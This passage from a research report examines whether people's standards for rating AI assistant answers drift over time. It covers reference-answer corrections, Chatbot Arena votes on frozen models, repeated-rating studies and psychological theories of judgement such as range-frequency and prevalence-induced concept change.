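where 60 is roughly the point around which people's use of the slider differed. An average person has a shift of 0 and a stretch of 1. In this sample, the researchers estimated that the stretch lay between 0.4 and 1.6 for 95% of people. Someone with no shift and a stretch of 1.6 would give 92 to an item that the average person rates 80, and 28 to one that the average person rates 40. With a stretch of 0.4, the ratings would be 68 and 52.

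Each person has two unknowns, so Benjamin and colleagues conclude that at least two fixed items are needed. They also show that correcting only for the shift generally gives biased results. The right correction depends on where the answers lie on the scale. Many demographic groups gave similar ratings on items averaging near 70 but diverged on items averaging near 55.

A third reference answer can show whether shift and stretch adequately describe the change in the standard. If they did, the middle reference in the worked example would have stayed at the same relative position between the low and high ones, but it moved from 45% of the way up in January to 55% in July. The choice of references therefore affects the estimate. Measured between the low and high references, the live average falls from 86% to 75%, a decline of 0.25 January stars instead of 0.37. The developer could be fairly confident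 that the answers got worse, but less confident about how much.

Although two items are enough in principle, a developer should not expect to correct each user's ratings individually. Even with eighteen items per person, the typical standard error of an individual's estimated stretch was 0.27, while the standard deviation of the estimates was only 0.38. Dividing by such an uncertain number can produce absurd values, so Benjamin and colleagues estimate averages and other group statistics instead. A panel with three reference answers would provide even less information about each user.

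They also had 2,472 people rate the items again, typically seven weeks later. About 55% of the variation in people's shifts carried over, compared with 89% for their stretches. A calibration at sign-up would soon be out of date, so users need to rate the reference answers in the same period as the live ones.

### When users change what they value

Health researchers face a similar problem when patients rate their own quality of life before and after treatment. They use "response shift" for a change in what a person's self-rating means. One form is recalibration, a change in the person's internal standard. Recalibration is *uniform* when all the answer options move equally and *non-uniform* when the scale stretches or shrinks. Another form is reprioritization, a change in what the person values.

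*Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) compares eleven ways of detecting response shift, including repeated ratings of the same vignettes. The paper classes a change in vignette ratings as reprioritization, not recalibration, and does not count vignettes among the methods that can correct a score. Both judgements are a problem for the proposed use of reference answers.

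People can change what they value in an answer without becoming stricter or more lenient overall. Suppose users come to care more about accuracy and less about charm. They would rate a charming answer with a mistake lower and a dry but correct answer higher. The average rating of the two could stay the same even though users' judgement of live answers had changed considerably. A developer could notice this if the reference answers had different strengths, but would then have to report the changes in their ratings separately.

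Correcting scores also depends on response consistency. Sébille and colleagues point out that the vignette method assumes that people's ratings of vignettes reflect how they assess their own health. This assumption is plausible for reference and live answers if both respond to similar requests and users rate them on the same form, although nobody appears to have tested it for assistant answers.

### The trouble with averaging stars

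Star ratings rank answers, but the step from three stars to four may not represent the same improvement as the step from four to five. Averaging treats the steps as equal, and if they aren't, the difference-in-differences can even change sign.

Suppose every user gives a reference answer three stars in January and every live answer four. In July, half the users give the reference answer four stars, and 40% of live answers get five, with all other ratings unchanged. The reference average has risen by 0.5 and the live average by 0.4. Subtracting the reference change from the live change gives −0.1, which indicates that live answers got slightly worse. Now suppose users regard the step from four stars to five as 1.5 times as large as the step from three to four. The live answers have then gained 0.6 and the reference answer still 0.5, so the same ratings indicate that live answers improved.

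It is unclear how often this would matter. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a study of subjective survey data, finds that most respondents treat the steps on a scale as equal or nearly so, and that large departures from this are rare. But people may use five stars differently from the scales in that study, and even a mild departure could affect a small result.

*Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) considers a more general model, in which each person can turn feelings into ratings in their own way. It requires differences in people's reporting habits to be unrelated to the factor under study. Here that factor is the date, and a drifting standard is related to the date by definition. The analyst therefore needs outside information about the standard, such as ratings of reference answers.

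Using reference answers with ratings close to those of the live answers reduces the risk from unequal steps, because both then cross the same thresholds. The threshold model also helps, because it uses the share of each star rating and doesn't assume equal steps, although it does assume a bell curve. A third option is the recoded variable C, which uses only order. Here it would record whether each user rated a live answer below, equal to or above each reference answer in the same round.

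The direction of some results doesn't depend on the spacing between star levels. If live answers receive the same share of each star rating in both months, their average stays flat for any spacing. If every reference answer also gets a larger share of ratings at or above each star level in the second month, its average rises for any spacing. The worked example would then show a decline, and the spacing would affect only its size. A developer would need to check the full distributions to know this, since two different sets of votes can both average 3.9.

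### Stricter users or more observant ones?

When the rating of a reference answer falls, users may have raised their thresholds or noticed more of its flaws. As with live answers, we can't tell which from the rating alone. Arena votes have this limitation too, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu acknowledge.

The subtraction removes any change in the threshold, but it removes the effect of closer scrutiny only if scrutiny lowers live and reference ratings equally. Scrutiny lowers a rating more when the answer has more errors to find. Suppose that users notice 20% of errors in January and 60% in July, and take off one star for each error they notice. The rating of a reference answer with one error falls by 0.4 stars. The average rating of live answers with an average of two errors falls by 0.8, although they are no worse than before. The subtraction then shows a decline of 0.4 stars. Perceived live quality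 has fallen by more than the perceived quality of the reference answer, but a developer who searched the latest release for a fault would not find the cause there.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose using answers with known flaws to separate the threshold from scrutiny. They leave the design open, but one possibility is to prepare two versions of a reference answer that are identical except for one error. A random half of the users rate the sound version, and the rest rate the one with the error. After giving their rating, users say which flaws they noticed, if any. Invented results might look like this:

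| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Sound version, average stars | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Version with the error, average stars | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Users who noticed the error | 20% | 50% |

The sound version's rating fell by 0.3 stars, which suggests a stricter standard. The rating of the version with the error fell by 0.9, so something else accounts for the other 0.6. In January, the error lowered the average rating by 0.4 stars and a fifth of users noticed it, so those users took off an average of 2 stars each. In July, it lowered the average by 1 star and half of users noticed it, which is again 2 stars each. Users who notice the error penalise it as heavily as before, but an extra 30% of users now notice it, which accounts for the other 0.6 stars.

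The gap between the two versions might instead grow while the number of people who notice the error stays the same. Users would then be penalising the error more heavily, which is a change in what they value.

The question about flaws has to come after the rating, because asking it first would prompt people to look for errors they would normally miss. It may still make them more watchful in the next round, so it would be safer to ask only some users each time. People may also report flaws that aren't there. Their answers about the sound version give an estimate of how often this happens, provided the auditors haven't missed any real flaws in it.

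### What a forced choice adds

Users can also look at two reference answers together and choose the better one, with no option to call it a tie or reject both. In the basic model, the chance that they choose answer A over answer B is

Φ((θ_A − θ_B) / (σ√2))

The √2 is there because users perceive each answer with its own random error. As in other relative verdicts, the threshold plays no part.

However, a change in scrutiny would show up if users chose between the sound version and the one with the error. Suppose anyone who notices the error chooses the sound version and everyone else guesses. If 20% notice it, 60% of users will choose the sound version (the 20% who noticed and half of the other 80%). If 50% notice it, the figure rises to 75%. This gives the developer evidence about scrutiny that doesn't rely on users' accounts of what they saw.

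Arena's relative verdicts separate a moved standard from changed answers slightly less well, because voters can reject both answers. When voters' thresholds rise, some comparisons that would have produced a winner become "both are bad" votes. The stronger model's share of the remaining wins stays the same only if the lost comparisons would have split between the models in the same proportion. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest asking voters for both a forced choice and a separate judgement of acceptability in every comparison, so that their response to one question doesn't affect whether their response to the other is recorded.

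Users' forced choices won't change if they find equally serious new flaws in both answers. Seeing two versions side by side can also draw attention to an error that people would miss in a single answer, so the forced choice should follow the individual ratings and use different people or a different pair. If users begin to click without reading, the share who choose the sound version will fall towards 50%, and the developer should then distrust the star ratings from the same round as well.

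## Have people's verdicts on unchanged AI output moved?

Between May 2023 and August 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena became harsher towards AI models that had not changed. Those models kept answering new prompts, so visitors were not judging the same answers each time. Far fewer people have rated exactly the same AI output twice, and their average ratings moved no more than chance could explain.

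### A million votes on frozen models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu used a log of votes released by LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena. Visitors saw the models' names only after voting, so they couldn't mark a model down for its age or reputation.

The log covers 129 models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu kept 33 dated versions that vendors publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 models whose weights anyone can download. They dropped 23 whose names could refer to a changing product. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen models.

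The overall share of "both are bad" votes can't show whether voters changed, because the models on the site were improving. A typical Arena model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. The invented figures below show how voters can become harsher without the overall share rising.

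| | Votes in January | "Both are bad" | Votes in July | "Both are bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pair of models | 800 | 25% | 200 | 33% |
| Strong pair of models | 200 | 10% | 800 | 18% |
| All votes | 1,000 | 22% | 1,000 | 21% |

Voters reject each pair 8 percentage points more often in July, but the overall share falls because most of the July votes concern the strong pair. Chen, Zheng and Zhu avoid this problem by giving every pair its own baseline:

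chance of a "both are bad" vote = α_p + β × months since May 2023

Here α_p, the "fixed effect" of pair p, accounts for everything constant about the two models, including how good they are, so the monthly change β depends only on how later votes on a pair differ from earlier votes on the same pair.

The average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%, and the estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month. The standard error of that estimate was 0.18, which allows for events that affect all votes in the same week, such as a news story or a fault on the site. Without that allowance, it would have been 0.07.

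Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, so the estimate mainly describes that year. The share for the same pairs was 6.5 points above its May 2023 level in December 2023 and 17.8 points above it in August 2024, an average rise of about 1.2 points a month.

Few pairs stayed on the site long enough to show the whole rise. The median pair, weighted by votes, was there for 2.1 months, so the fifteen-month path is a chain of shorter, overlapping comparisons. It has the same weakness as the chain of vignettes that King and colleagues suggested for long surveys.

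Fourteen model pairs can be checked directly, without a chain. Each received at least 50 votes between May and October 2023 and at least 50 more between February and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came about five months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by roughly 1.5 percentage points a month. The pairs included some of the best models of 2023 as well as small ones.

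### The ranking held in 2024

If voters had simply become careless, they should also have become worse at picking the better answer. To test this, Chen, Zheng and Zhu gave each model a single strength rating based on its wins and losses over the whole period. In 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes (votes for one of the two answers), with a trend of 0.00 points a month. Over the seven and a half months of data from that year, this share could have changed by up to 1.9 points in either direction, given the statistical uncertainty, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

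In 2023, however, the stronger model's share fell early on, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. The fall may mean little, because there were few votes in those months and they covered a small set of early models. Voters may also have become worse at telling answers apart, or many of the new "both are bad" votes might otherwise have gone to the stronger model. The evidence for a stable ranking therefore covers only 2024.

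*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that careless Arena votes are hard to detect because they look like honest votes on two answers of similar quality. But random clicking can't explain much of the drift. If an extra tenth of voters began to press the four buttons at random, "both are bad" votes would rise only from 17.2% to 18.0%, and the stronger model's share of decisive votes would fall from 66.5% to about 65.2%. Visitors who press "both are bad" without reading are harder to rule out, since they would raise the share of "both are bad" votes without changing the ranking.

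### Returning voters and new ones

The average could also have risen because harsher people joined the site. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore compared each voter's earlier and later votes. Among 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. In 3,437 cases where the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points a month, though with a much larger standard error of 0.68.

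New voters were harsher too. On their first recorded vote, people who arrived in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than people who arrived in May 2023 and judged the same pair. If these voters really were new, practice on Arena can't explain the difference.

The repeat voters in the log may not all be the same people, because the log tracks network addresses. An office or a family can share one address, so what looks like one voter may be several. Someone who switches from home broadband to a phone gets a new address, and the log then counts an experienced voter as a newcomer. Neither problem would obviously create a steady rise, but both make it harder to tell whether voters changed or were replaced by other people.

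People who voted for longer than a month were also unusual. They made up 6% of the addresses and cast 29% of the votes. People who keep returning to a site for comparing chatbots probably follow the field more closely than most people who use an assistant at work, and their standards may change faster.

### Prompts, servers and the website

Even with the same models and voters, the answers could have become worse. Visitors may have asked harder questions, or the companies hosting the models may have changed how they ran them. The log contains no prompts or answers, but it records the language, the length of the conversation and whether the prompt involved code or mathematics. LMSYS also had a language model label every prompt for seven features, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge.

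Adjusting for prompt content and conversation length lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. The rise also appeared in each of the seven most common languages. Chen, Zheng and Zhu then repeated the analysis on groups of votes where particular explanations should matter less. The last column below divides the monthly rise by the average share.

| Votes included | Average share "both are bad" | Monthly rise, points | Rise as a proportion of the average |
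|---|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 17.1% | 1.71 | 10% |
| Easy English prompts, single question | 14.7% | 1.30 | 9% |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 13.0% | 1.41 | 11% |
| Models with downloadable weights | 23.2% | 2.12 | 9% |
| Models with stable answer length | 11.9% | 1.16 | 10% |
| Pairs judged over at least six months | 12.4% | 1.10 | 9% |

"Both are bad" votes rise at roughly the same proportional rate in every group, by about a tenth of the group's average per month. The absolute rise is smaller in some of the stricter tests, but those groups had fewer such votes to begin with, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that harder prompts or changed servers caused part of the drift. The groups cover different months and models, so their rates are not strictly comparable.

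The row on answer length tests whether the hosts changed how they ran the models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked whether 40 frozen models kept writing answers of the same length, allowing for the opposing model and the length and language of the prompt. Only eight did. Answers from llama-3-70b-instruct grew by about 6% a month, while those from gpt-4-0125-preview shrank by 4%. The hosts may have changed something, or visitors may have asked for different things. Either way, the output of most of these frozen models changed.

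LMSYS also edited the code of the voting page 56 times, and eleven of those edits were large. Jumps in the vote averaged 1.6 points both at the large edits and at dates picked for comparison. The vote rose by 2.61 points a month within the periods between large edits, but by 1.03 within the much shorter periods between consecutive edits of any size, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

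Unrecorded features of the prompts are harder to dismiss. A label such as "complex" applies equally to a tricky question and an extremely tricky one, and visitors may have learned which questions make chatbots fail. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated that such hidden features would have to be linked to the passage of time 36 times as strongly as the recorded ones to account for the whole rise, if all prompt features together explain 2.6% of the variation in votes. If all the features explain 10%, the figure drops to 2.7 times. The recorded features explain 2%, and nobody knows how much the hidden ones would add.

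### Why a shared drift need not be a changed standard

The correction described in the previous section, which used votes on other models' pairs, removed most of the rise. Before the correction, seventeen of the eighteen frozen models had a significant rise on their own pairs, so a developer who tracked each model separately would have concluded that those seventeen had got worse. After the correction, three still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

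This is good evidence that the drift affected nearly all the models, so faults in a few of them are an unlikely cause. It doesn't show that the voters' standards changed, because the correction subtracts anything that moved the votes on other pairs in the same month. Harder prompts would have moved those votes too, since all the models got their prompts from the same public.

Suppose harder prompts lower the perceived quality of both answers by 5 points. In the study's model of a vote, this has the same effect as raising the visitor's threshold by 5. The better answer still ranks higher in both cases, so the flat ranking can't distinguish between these explanations either.

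Rising expectations remain the most plausible explanation, because the drift persisted after every check on the prompts that the log allowed. The case rests on those checks, not on the success of the correction. Even then, the votes don't show whether users expected more or examined the answers more closely.

### One research idea, rated twice

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University rate seven short research ideas in each of two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. A language model generated six of the ideas in each round. The seventh came from a published paper close to the participant's field and appeared unchanged in both rounds. Zhang and colleagues had another model rewrite it in the same format as the AI ideas, shuffled the order, and did not tell participants that anything would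 be repeated.

Participants scored each idea's overall quality from 0 to 10. On average, they gave the repeated idea 0.44 points more in the second round. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the data are compatible with both a full point of extra leniency and none. Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation with several rules for excluding outliers. The increase ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points, but it was statistically significant under only one rule, which removed three people.

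Individual ratings moved much more than the average. The scores' reliability was 0.586, meaning that about 59% of the variation came from lasting differences between participants and their ideas, and the rest from changes between rounds. A participant's score would have to move by about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale before one could be confident that their view had changed. Ratings of narrower qualities were often even less stable, especially those of how clearly the idea was written.

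The study shows that researchers give noticeably different scores to the same idea on different days. According to its title, scientific judgment drifts, but it is still unclear whether the researchers became more lenient as a group.

### Did the AI ideas improve?

The repeated idea also served as a reference item. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an automatic judge on the first round's ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. Participants rated the new selection 0.29 points higher than the old one, so at face value the tuning had worked.

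The researchers then subtracted the change in each participant's rating of the repeated idea. This turned the gain of 0.29 into a loss of 0.156, and they concluded that the improvement had disappeared once they allowed for drift. But the confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from −0.766 to 0.454. That range includes both the full original gain and a substantial decline, so the study does not show whether the new selection was better.

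Most of this uncertainty comes from the correction. The corrected figure has a standard error of about 0.31, and the change in the repeated idea alone has a standard error of about 0.28. Each participant gave only one reference rating per round, so the correction is noisy, and subtracting it can hide a real improvement as easily as it can remove a false one. A developer would need more reference items or more raters to reduce that noise.

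The reference was also an awkward match for the AI ideas, because it came from a published, cited paper and participants scored it much higher. The subtraction works only if people became more lenient towards good and mediocre ideas by the same amount. Participants who rated the repeated idea highly did not appear to shift differently from those who rated it low, but 63 people each rating one idea is too little data to rule out a difference.

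Some of the AI ideas can serve as a better-matched reference because they appeared in both rounds. The automatic judge picked from the same pool of 100 ideas per participant each time, and on average 2.78 of the six ideas were repeated. When Zhang and colleagues left out the repeated ideas, the raw gain was 0.57 points instead of 0.29, so participants can't have raised their scores for those ideas much. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the change in those scores at close to zero.

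If the study had used these ideas as the reference, there would have been little drift to subtract, and most of the gain would have remained. The choice of reference could therefore have reversed the study's conclusion, though this estimate is only a hint because it ignores differences between participants in how many ideas recurred.

A separate group of 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas in both rounds, six of them written by AI. Their scores rose by 0.13 points on average, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues ran this group to see whether familiarity with the survey raises scores by itself, and they took the small change as some evidence that it doesn't. It is equally some evidence that raters hadn't become more lenient in general, since that should have raised this group's scores too. Neither conclusion is firm, because the interval includes the 0.44 points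 from the main study.

### Harsher in one study, perhaps kinder in the other

| | Arena votes | Repeated research idea |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Anonymous visitors to a public website | 63 researchers at one university |
| Time covered | Fifteen months, with a median of 2.1 months per pair | Two rounds, a median of 23 days apart |
| What stayed fixed | The models | The full text |
| What could still change | Prompts, answers, voters and website | The raters and their familiarity with the idea |
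| Verdict | Whether both answers are bad | Overall quality from 0 to 10 |
| Change | Harsher by 1.71 points a month | More lenient by 0.44 points, possibly by chance |

The two results point in opposite directions but don't contradict each other. At the pace seen on Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes would rise by about 1.3 percentage points in 23 days. A change of that size would be far too small to detect in 63 pairs of scores. The raters also had different experiences, which several theories predict would push standards in different directions. Arena's visitors used steadily better models, while the researchers spent their two sessions reading AI ideas that they mostly thought were worse than the repeated one.

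### How much do verdicts vary without any drift?

The same person often gives the same AI answer different scores for no apparent reason. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, for cases where someone had scored an identical prompt and answer from the same model more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Another rated a correct explanation of the rules for hiding a geocache at 89 one time and 15 another.

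Ghafouri and colleagues list 44 such cases, with an average difference of 35 points. They selected cases that differed by at least 15 points, so the list can't show how common such differences are. Some of the exchanges were also part of longer conversations (one begins by thanking the chatbot for its advice), and the earlier messages may have affected the score.

Random differences of this kind cancel out in a large enough group, but a problem arises if careless raters also lean in one direction. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. If such raters joined or left a panel, its average would move even though nobody's standard had changed. Part of the 13-point gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little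 room to be inconsistent.

Relative verdicts are noisy too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They stuck with their first choice 74% of the time when they had called it "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". So the flat ranking on Arena means that inconsistent choices did not lean increasingly towards the weaker model, not that individual choices were stable.

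The question raters are asked also matters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale. Two annotators' ratings of the same pair were within one point of each other in 84.1% of comparisons for similarity of form, 81.5% for meaning and 78.1% for overall similarity. These figures measure agreement between people, not one person's consistency over time. People can check similarity by comparing the two texts, whereas quality depends more on what the rater wants, so it would be unwise to expect as much agreement about usefulness.

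### Ratings of live answers over days and weeks

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked ordinary users to re-rate identical assistant answers to see whether their standards had changed, and none appears to show that users' standards for such answers have fallen. Some studies have followed the same people over time as they used one assistant, but they rated new answers each day.

Ratings rose in two of these studies. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. They came to see it as more competent and useful, whether or not it had personal information about them. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion program for two weeks, and their average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second.

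Both increases could be due to lower standards or to several other causes. The companion program remembered earlier sessions, so its answers may have improved. Its users also wrote shorter messages as the days passed, which suggests they had learned how to use it. Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a different topic each day. They also excluded anyone who missed a session, so the people who stayed may have been those who liked the chatbot most.

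Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had better control over the model in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to make several versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal. Each of about 2,000 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks and rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation.

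At first, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points per conversation, while ratings of the cold versions had risen by 0.19. Because the ratings moved in opposite directions, participants becoming stricter or more lenient overall can't alone explain the change. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people got used to the warmth.

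Participants also rated how helpful the model was, and the trends in these ratings did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions. However, helpfulness ratings for emotional topics declined relative to those for political topics, by about 0.28 points per conversation. Averaging across all topics and versions would have hidden most of these changes, and asking only about helpfulness would have missed the change in how engaging people found the two styles.

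## What moves a rating standard, and in which direction?

People judge most things by comparing them with similar things they have met before. A user's standard should therefore rise or fall with the quality of the answers they see. Psychologists explain this comparison in several ways, which predict different ratings for the same reference answer. Social pressure can also move a standard, often towards leniency. Most of the evidence comes from studies of material other than assistant answers, such as coloured dots and synthetic speech.

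### Getting used to better answers

According to Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, people judge each thing against a neutral point that pools their past experience of similar things. Helson called this point the adaptation level. In a simplified version, each new answer pulls the level a little towards itself:

new level = old level + λ × (quality of the latest answer − old level)

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the level moves. The user's rating depends on how far an answer is above or below the level.

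Suppose a user's level is 60, λ is 0.01, and she switches to an assistant whose answers all have a quality of 80. The first answer raises her level by only 0.2 points, but a hundred answers raise it by nearly 13. A reference answer with a quality of 65, which used to be 5 points above her level, is now almost 8 points below it. Such slow adaptation would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that seeing one strong model did not make Arena visitors harsher in their next vote.

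If live answers keep improving at a steady rate, users' rating standard eventually trails them by a constant distance. Ratings of live answers then stay flat while ratings of the reference answer keep falling. Psychologists who study happiness call this pattern the hedonic treadmill.

Data from Arena give the theory some support. Chen and colleagues compared votes on unchanged pairs with the average strength of all the models on the site that month. For every 100-point rise in average strength, "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 7.3 percentage points. (A model with a 100-point lead should score about 64% against the weaker one.) But average strength rose almost in a straight line over the period, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the votes equally well. The arrival of individual models doesn't settle the matter, because "both are bad" votes rose by 5.0 percentage points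 when a version of GPT-4o appeared but fell by 1.3 when a version of GPT-4 Turbo did.

In expectation-confirmation theory, a rival account, satisfaction depends on how a product compares with what its user expected. Studies of the theory have mostly measured expectations of the product itself. If only those expectations matter, someone who uses a single assistant will judge it by its own past performance, however much its competitors improve. In Helson's theory, a competitor affects the person's standard as soon as they try it. A developer could test the two theories against each other by asking panel members which other assistants they use and checking whether reference ratings fall further among those who have tried better ones.

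Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that people react more strongly when a product falls short of their expectations than when it exceeds them. Reference ratings might therefore fall more after an assistant's answers improve than they rise after its answers get worse by the same amount.

### Rank and range

In adaptation-level theory, past experience acts through a kind of average. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, published in 1965, takes account of how the other items are spread out. A person's judgement J of an item combines two quantities:

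J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R = (item's quality − lowest quality met) / (highest quality met − lowest quality met)

F = number of items ranked below it / number of other items

R is the item's position between the worst and the best, F is its position in the ranking, and w is the weight people give R. All three run from 0 to 1. On a five-star scale, the predicted rating is 1 + 4J.

The table applies the formula to a reference answer with a quality of 60, which a user sees among four live answers. The figures are invented, and w is 0.5.

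| What the user has met | Qualities, including the reference | Average | R | F | Stars for the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Weak answers become rarer | 40, 60, 70, 75, 80 | 65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Very weak answers disappear | 55, 60, 70, 75, 80 | 68 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| One outstanding answer appears | 40, 50, 60, 70, 120 | 68 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

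The last two rows have the same average, but range-frequency theory predicts ratings for the reference answer that differ by more than half a star. A standard that followed only the average would produce the same rating in both rows.

The theory also implies that ratings of reference answers will shift by different amounts depending on the answers' quality. In the second row, answers with qualities of 40 and 80 still get one star and five stars, while the reference answer between them loses half a star. If the developer then added half a star to the ratings of live answers near the top to correct for stricter users, those answers would appear to have improved when they had not.

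Reference answers are also part of the set that users compare. If the developer added a very poor reference answer, with a quality of 20, to the January set, the predicted rating of the middle answer would rise from 3.0 to 3.5. This effect should largely cancel out between rounds that use the same references, but adding or removing one partway through could make ratings jump.

### When blue dots become rare

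In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) examined what happens to a category when its clear members become scarce. They showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and asked whether each dot was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of this range throughout. For the other group, the share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then 40%, 28% and 16% for 50 dots each, and 6% from the 351st dot onwards.

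The first group judged identical colours the same way at the end as at the beginning. The second group came to call more of the in-between dots blue, including colours they had earlier classed as not blue. The shift appeared mainly in the middle of the range, because very purple and very blue dots were easy to classify.

This first experiment had only 21 usable participants, but the result held up in several variations. The shift still occurred when Levari and colleagues told people that blue dots would become less common, and when they asked people to judge each colour the same way throughout. They promised another group a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants. The shift in this group was smaller than in a group without instructions, but still clear. Most participants had no chance of winning the bonus, so a stronger incentive might have reduced the shift further. Even so,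 a developer can't keep a panel's standard fixed just by asking its members to be consistent.

The effect also worked in reverse. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, participants called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

Another experiment is closer to judging written answers. Participants read 240 proposals for scientific studies and decided whether researchers should be allowed to carry them out. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

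Range-frequency theory offers an explanation. At first, half of all dots were more purple than a dot in the middle of the range, and by the end 94% were. The middle dot's F therefore rose from 0.50 to 0.94 while its R stayed at 0.50. With w at 0.5, its J rose from 0.50 to 0.72, so it should seem bluer than before. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor describe a later study by Levari that supports this. Extending the range of the rare category, which kept the in-between items at the same relative position, weakened or removed the effect. But they also report that judgements of body size shifted for women and not for men, which the theory alone can't explain.

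An assistant's serious errors could be like the blue dots. As they become rare, users may start to treat a clumsy sentence or a missing detail as an error. They would then rate borderline reference answers lower, while their ratings of clearly good and clearly bad ones would hardly change. If serious errors became common, users would rate borderline answers higher.

Other experiments have found the opposite effect, with people becoming less willing to report something once it is rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of medical images, notes that the direction can depend on whether people learn after each judgement if they were right. A programmer often finds out within minutes that an assistant's code doesn't run, while someone who asks it for advice may never learn that the advice was wrong. Their standards could drift in different directions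 even if they use the same model, so a panel average might hide both changes.

Context may also change how an item looks, not just what people call it. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports two experiments that reproduced the colour shift. In a separate task, participants judged how similar the colours were without naming them. These judgements also differed between people who saw equal numbers from both categories and people who saw 90% from one. If the same happens with assistant answers, the perceived quality of a reference answer will change between rounds, which violates vignette equivalence. The developer could still use the reference answer to detect that users' judgement had changed, but couldn't attribute the whole change to the users' thresholds.

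### Old synthetic voices rated again

The clearest case of old material receiving lower ratings years later comes from speech synthesis, in which software turns text into speech. In the Blizzard Challenge, a contest that began in 2005, research groups build voices from shared recordings and listeners rate them from 1 to 5. The average rating is called the mean opinion score.

In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate selected systems from the 2013 contest alongside four modern ones. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. Their order stayed the same, although the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

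Listeners may have raised their standards over nine years of hearing better synthetic voices. They may also have marked the old voices down because better ones were in the same test. The study can't separate these explanations, and the two tests had different listeners.

A second set of tests suggests that the other voices in a test can have a large effect on ratings by themselves. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, began with ratings of 187 systems from a single test. They then asked new listeners to rate only the best 93, 46, 23 or 11 of them. In the test with 11 systems, the lowest-ranked one scored 1.28 points lower than it had among all 187. Nobody in the original test had given any of the 11 the lowest mark, but many of the new listeners did.

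Speech researchers call this tendency to use the whole scale, whatever the quality of the samples, range-equalizing bias. It was only partial here, since listeners still gave high marks more often than low ones and the best voices barely lost any points. Some of the change may also have come from the listeners, who were Japanese speakers in the original test and native English speakers in the new ones. Even so, scores can drop by a full point without nine years of rising expectations. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* describes four later experiments in which scores depended on both the weaker and the stronger systems in the test.

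The order of the systems changed much less than their scores, so relative judgements were more stable than absolute ones, as on Arena in 2024. *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) describes the test of all 187 systems, most of which came from contests held between 2008 and 2020. Within each contest, the correlation between the old and new average scores was at least 0.91, but the typical difference between a system's old and new scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.77 points, depending on the contest.

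The other items in a test can still affect scores when some items are fixed. In MUSHRA tests, listeners rate several samples together with a reference recording and one or more fixed anchor recordings. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which the anchors stayed the same but scores still changed with the proportion of good and bad samples in the test.

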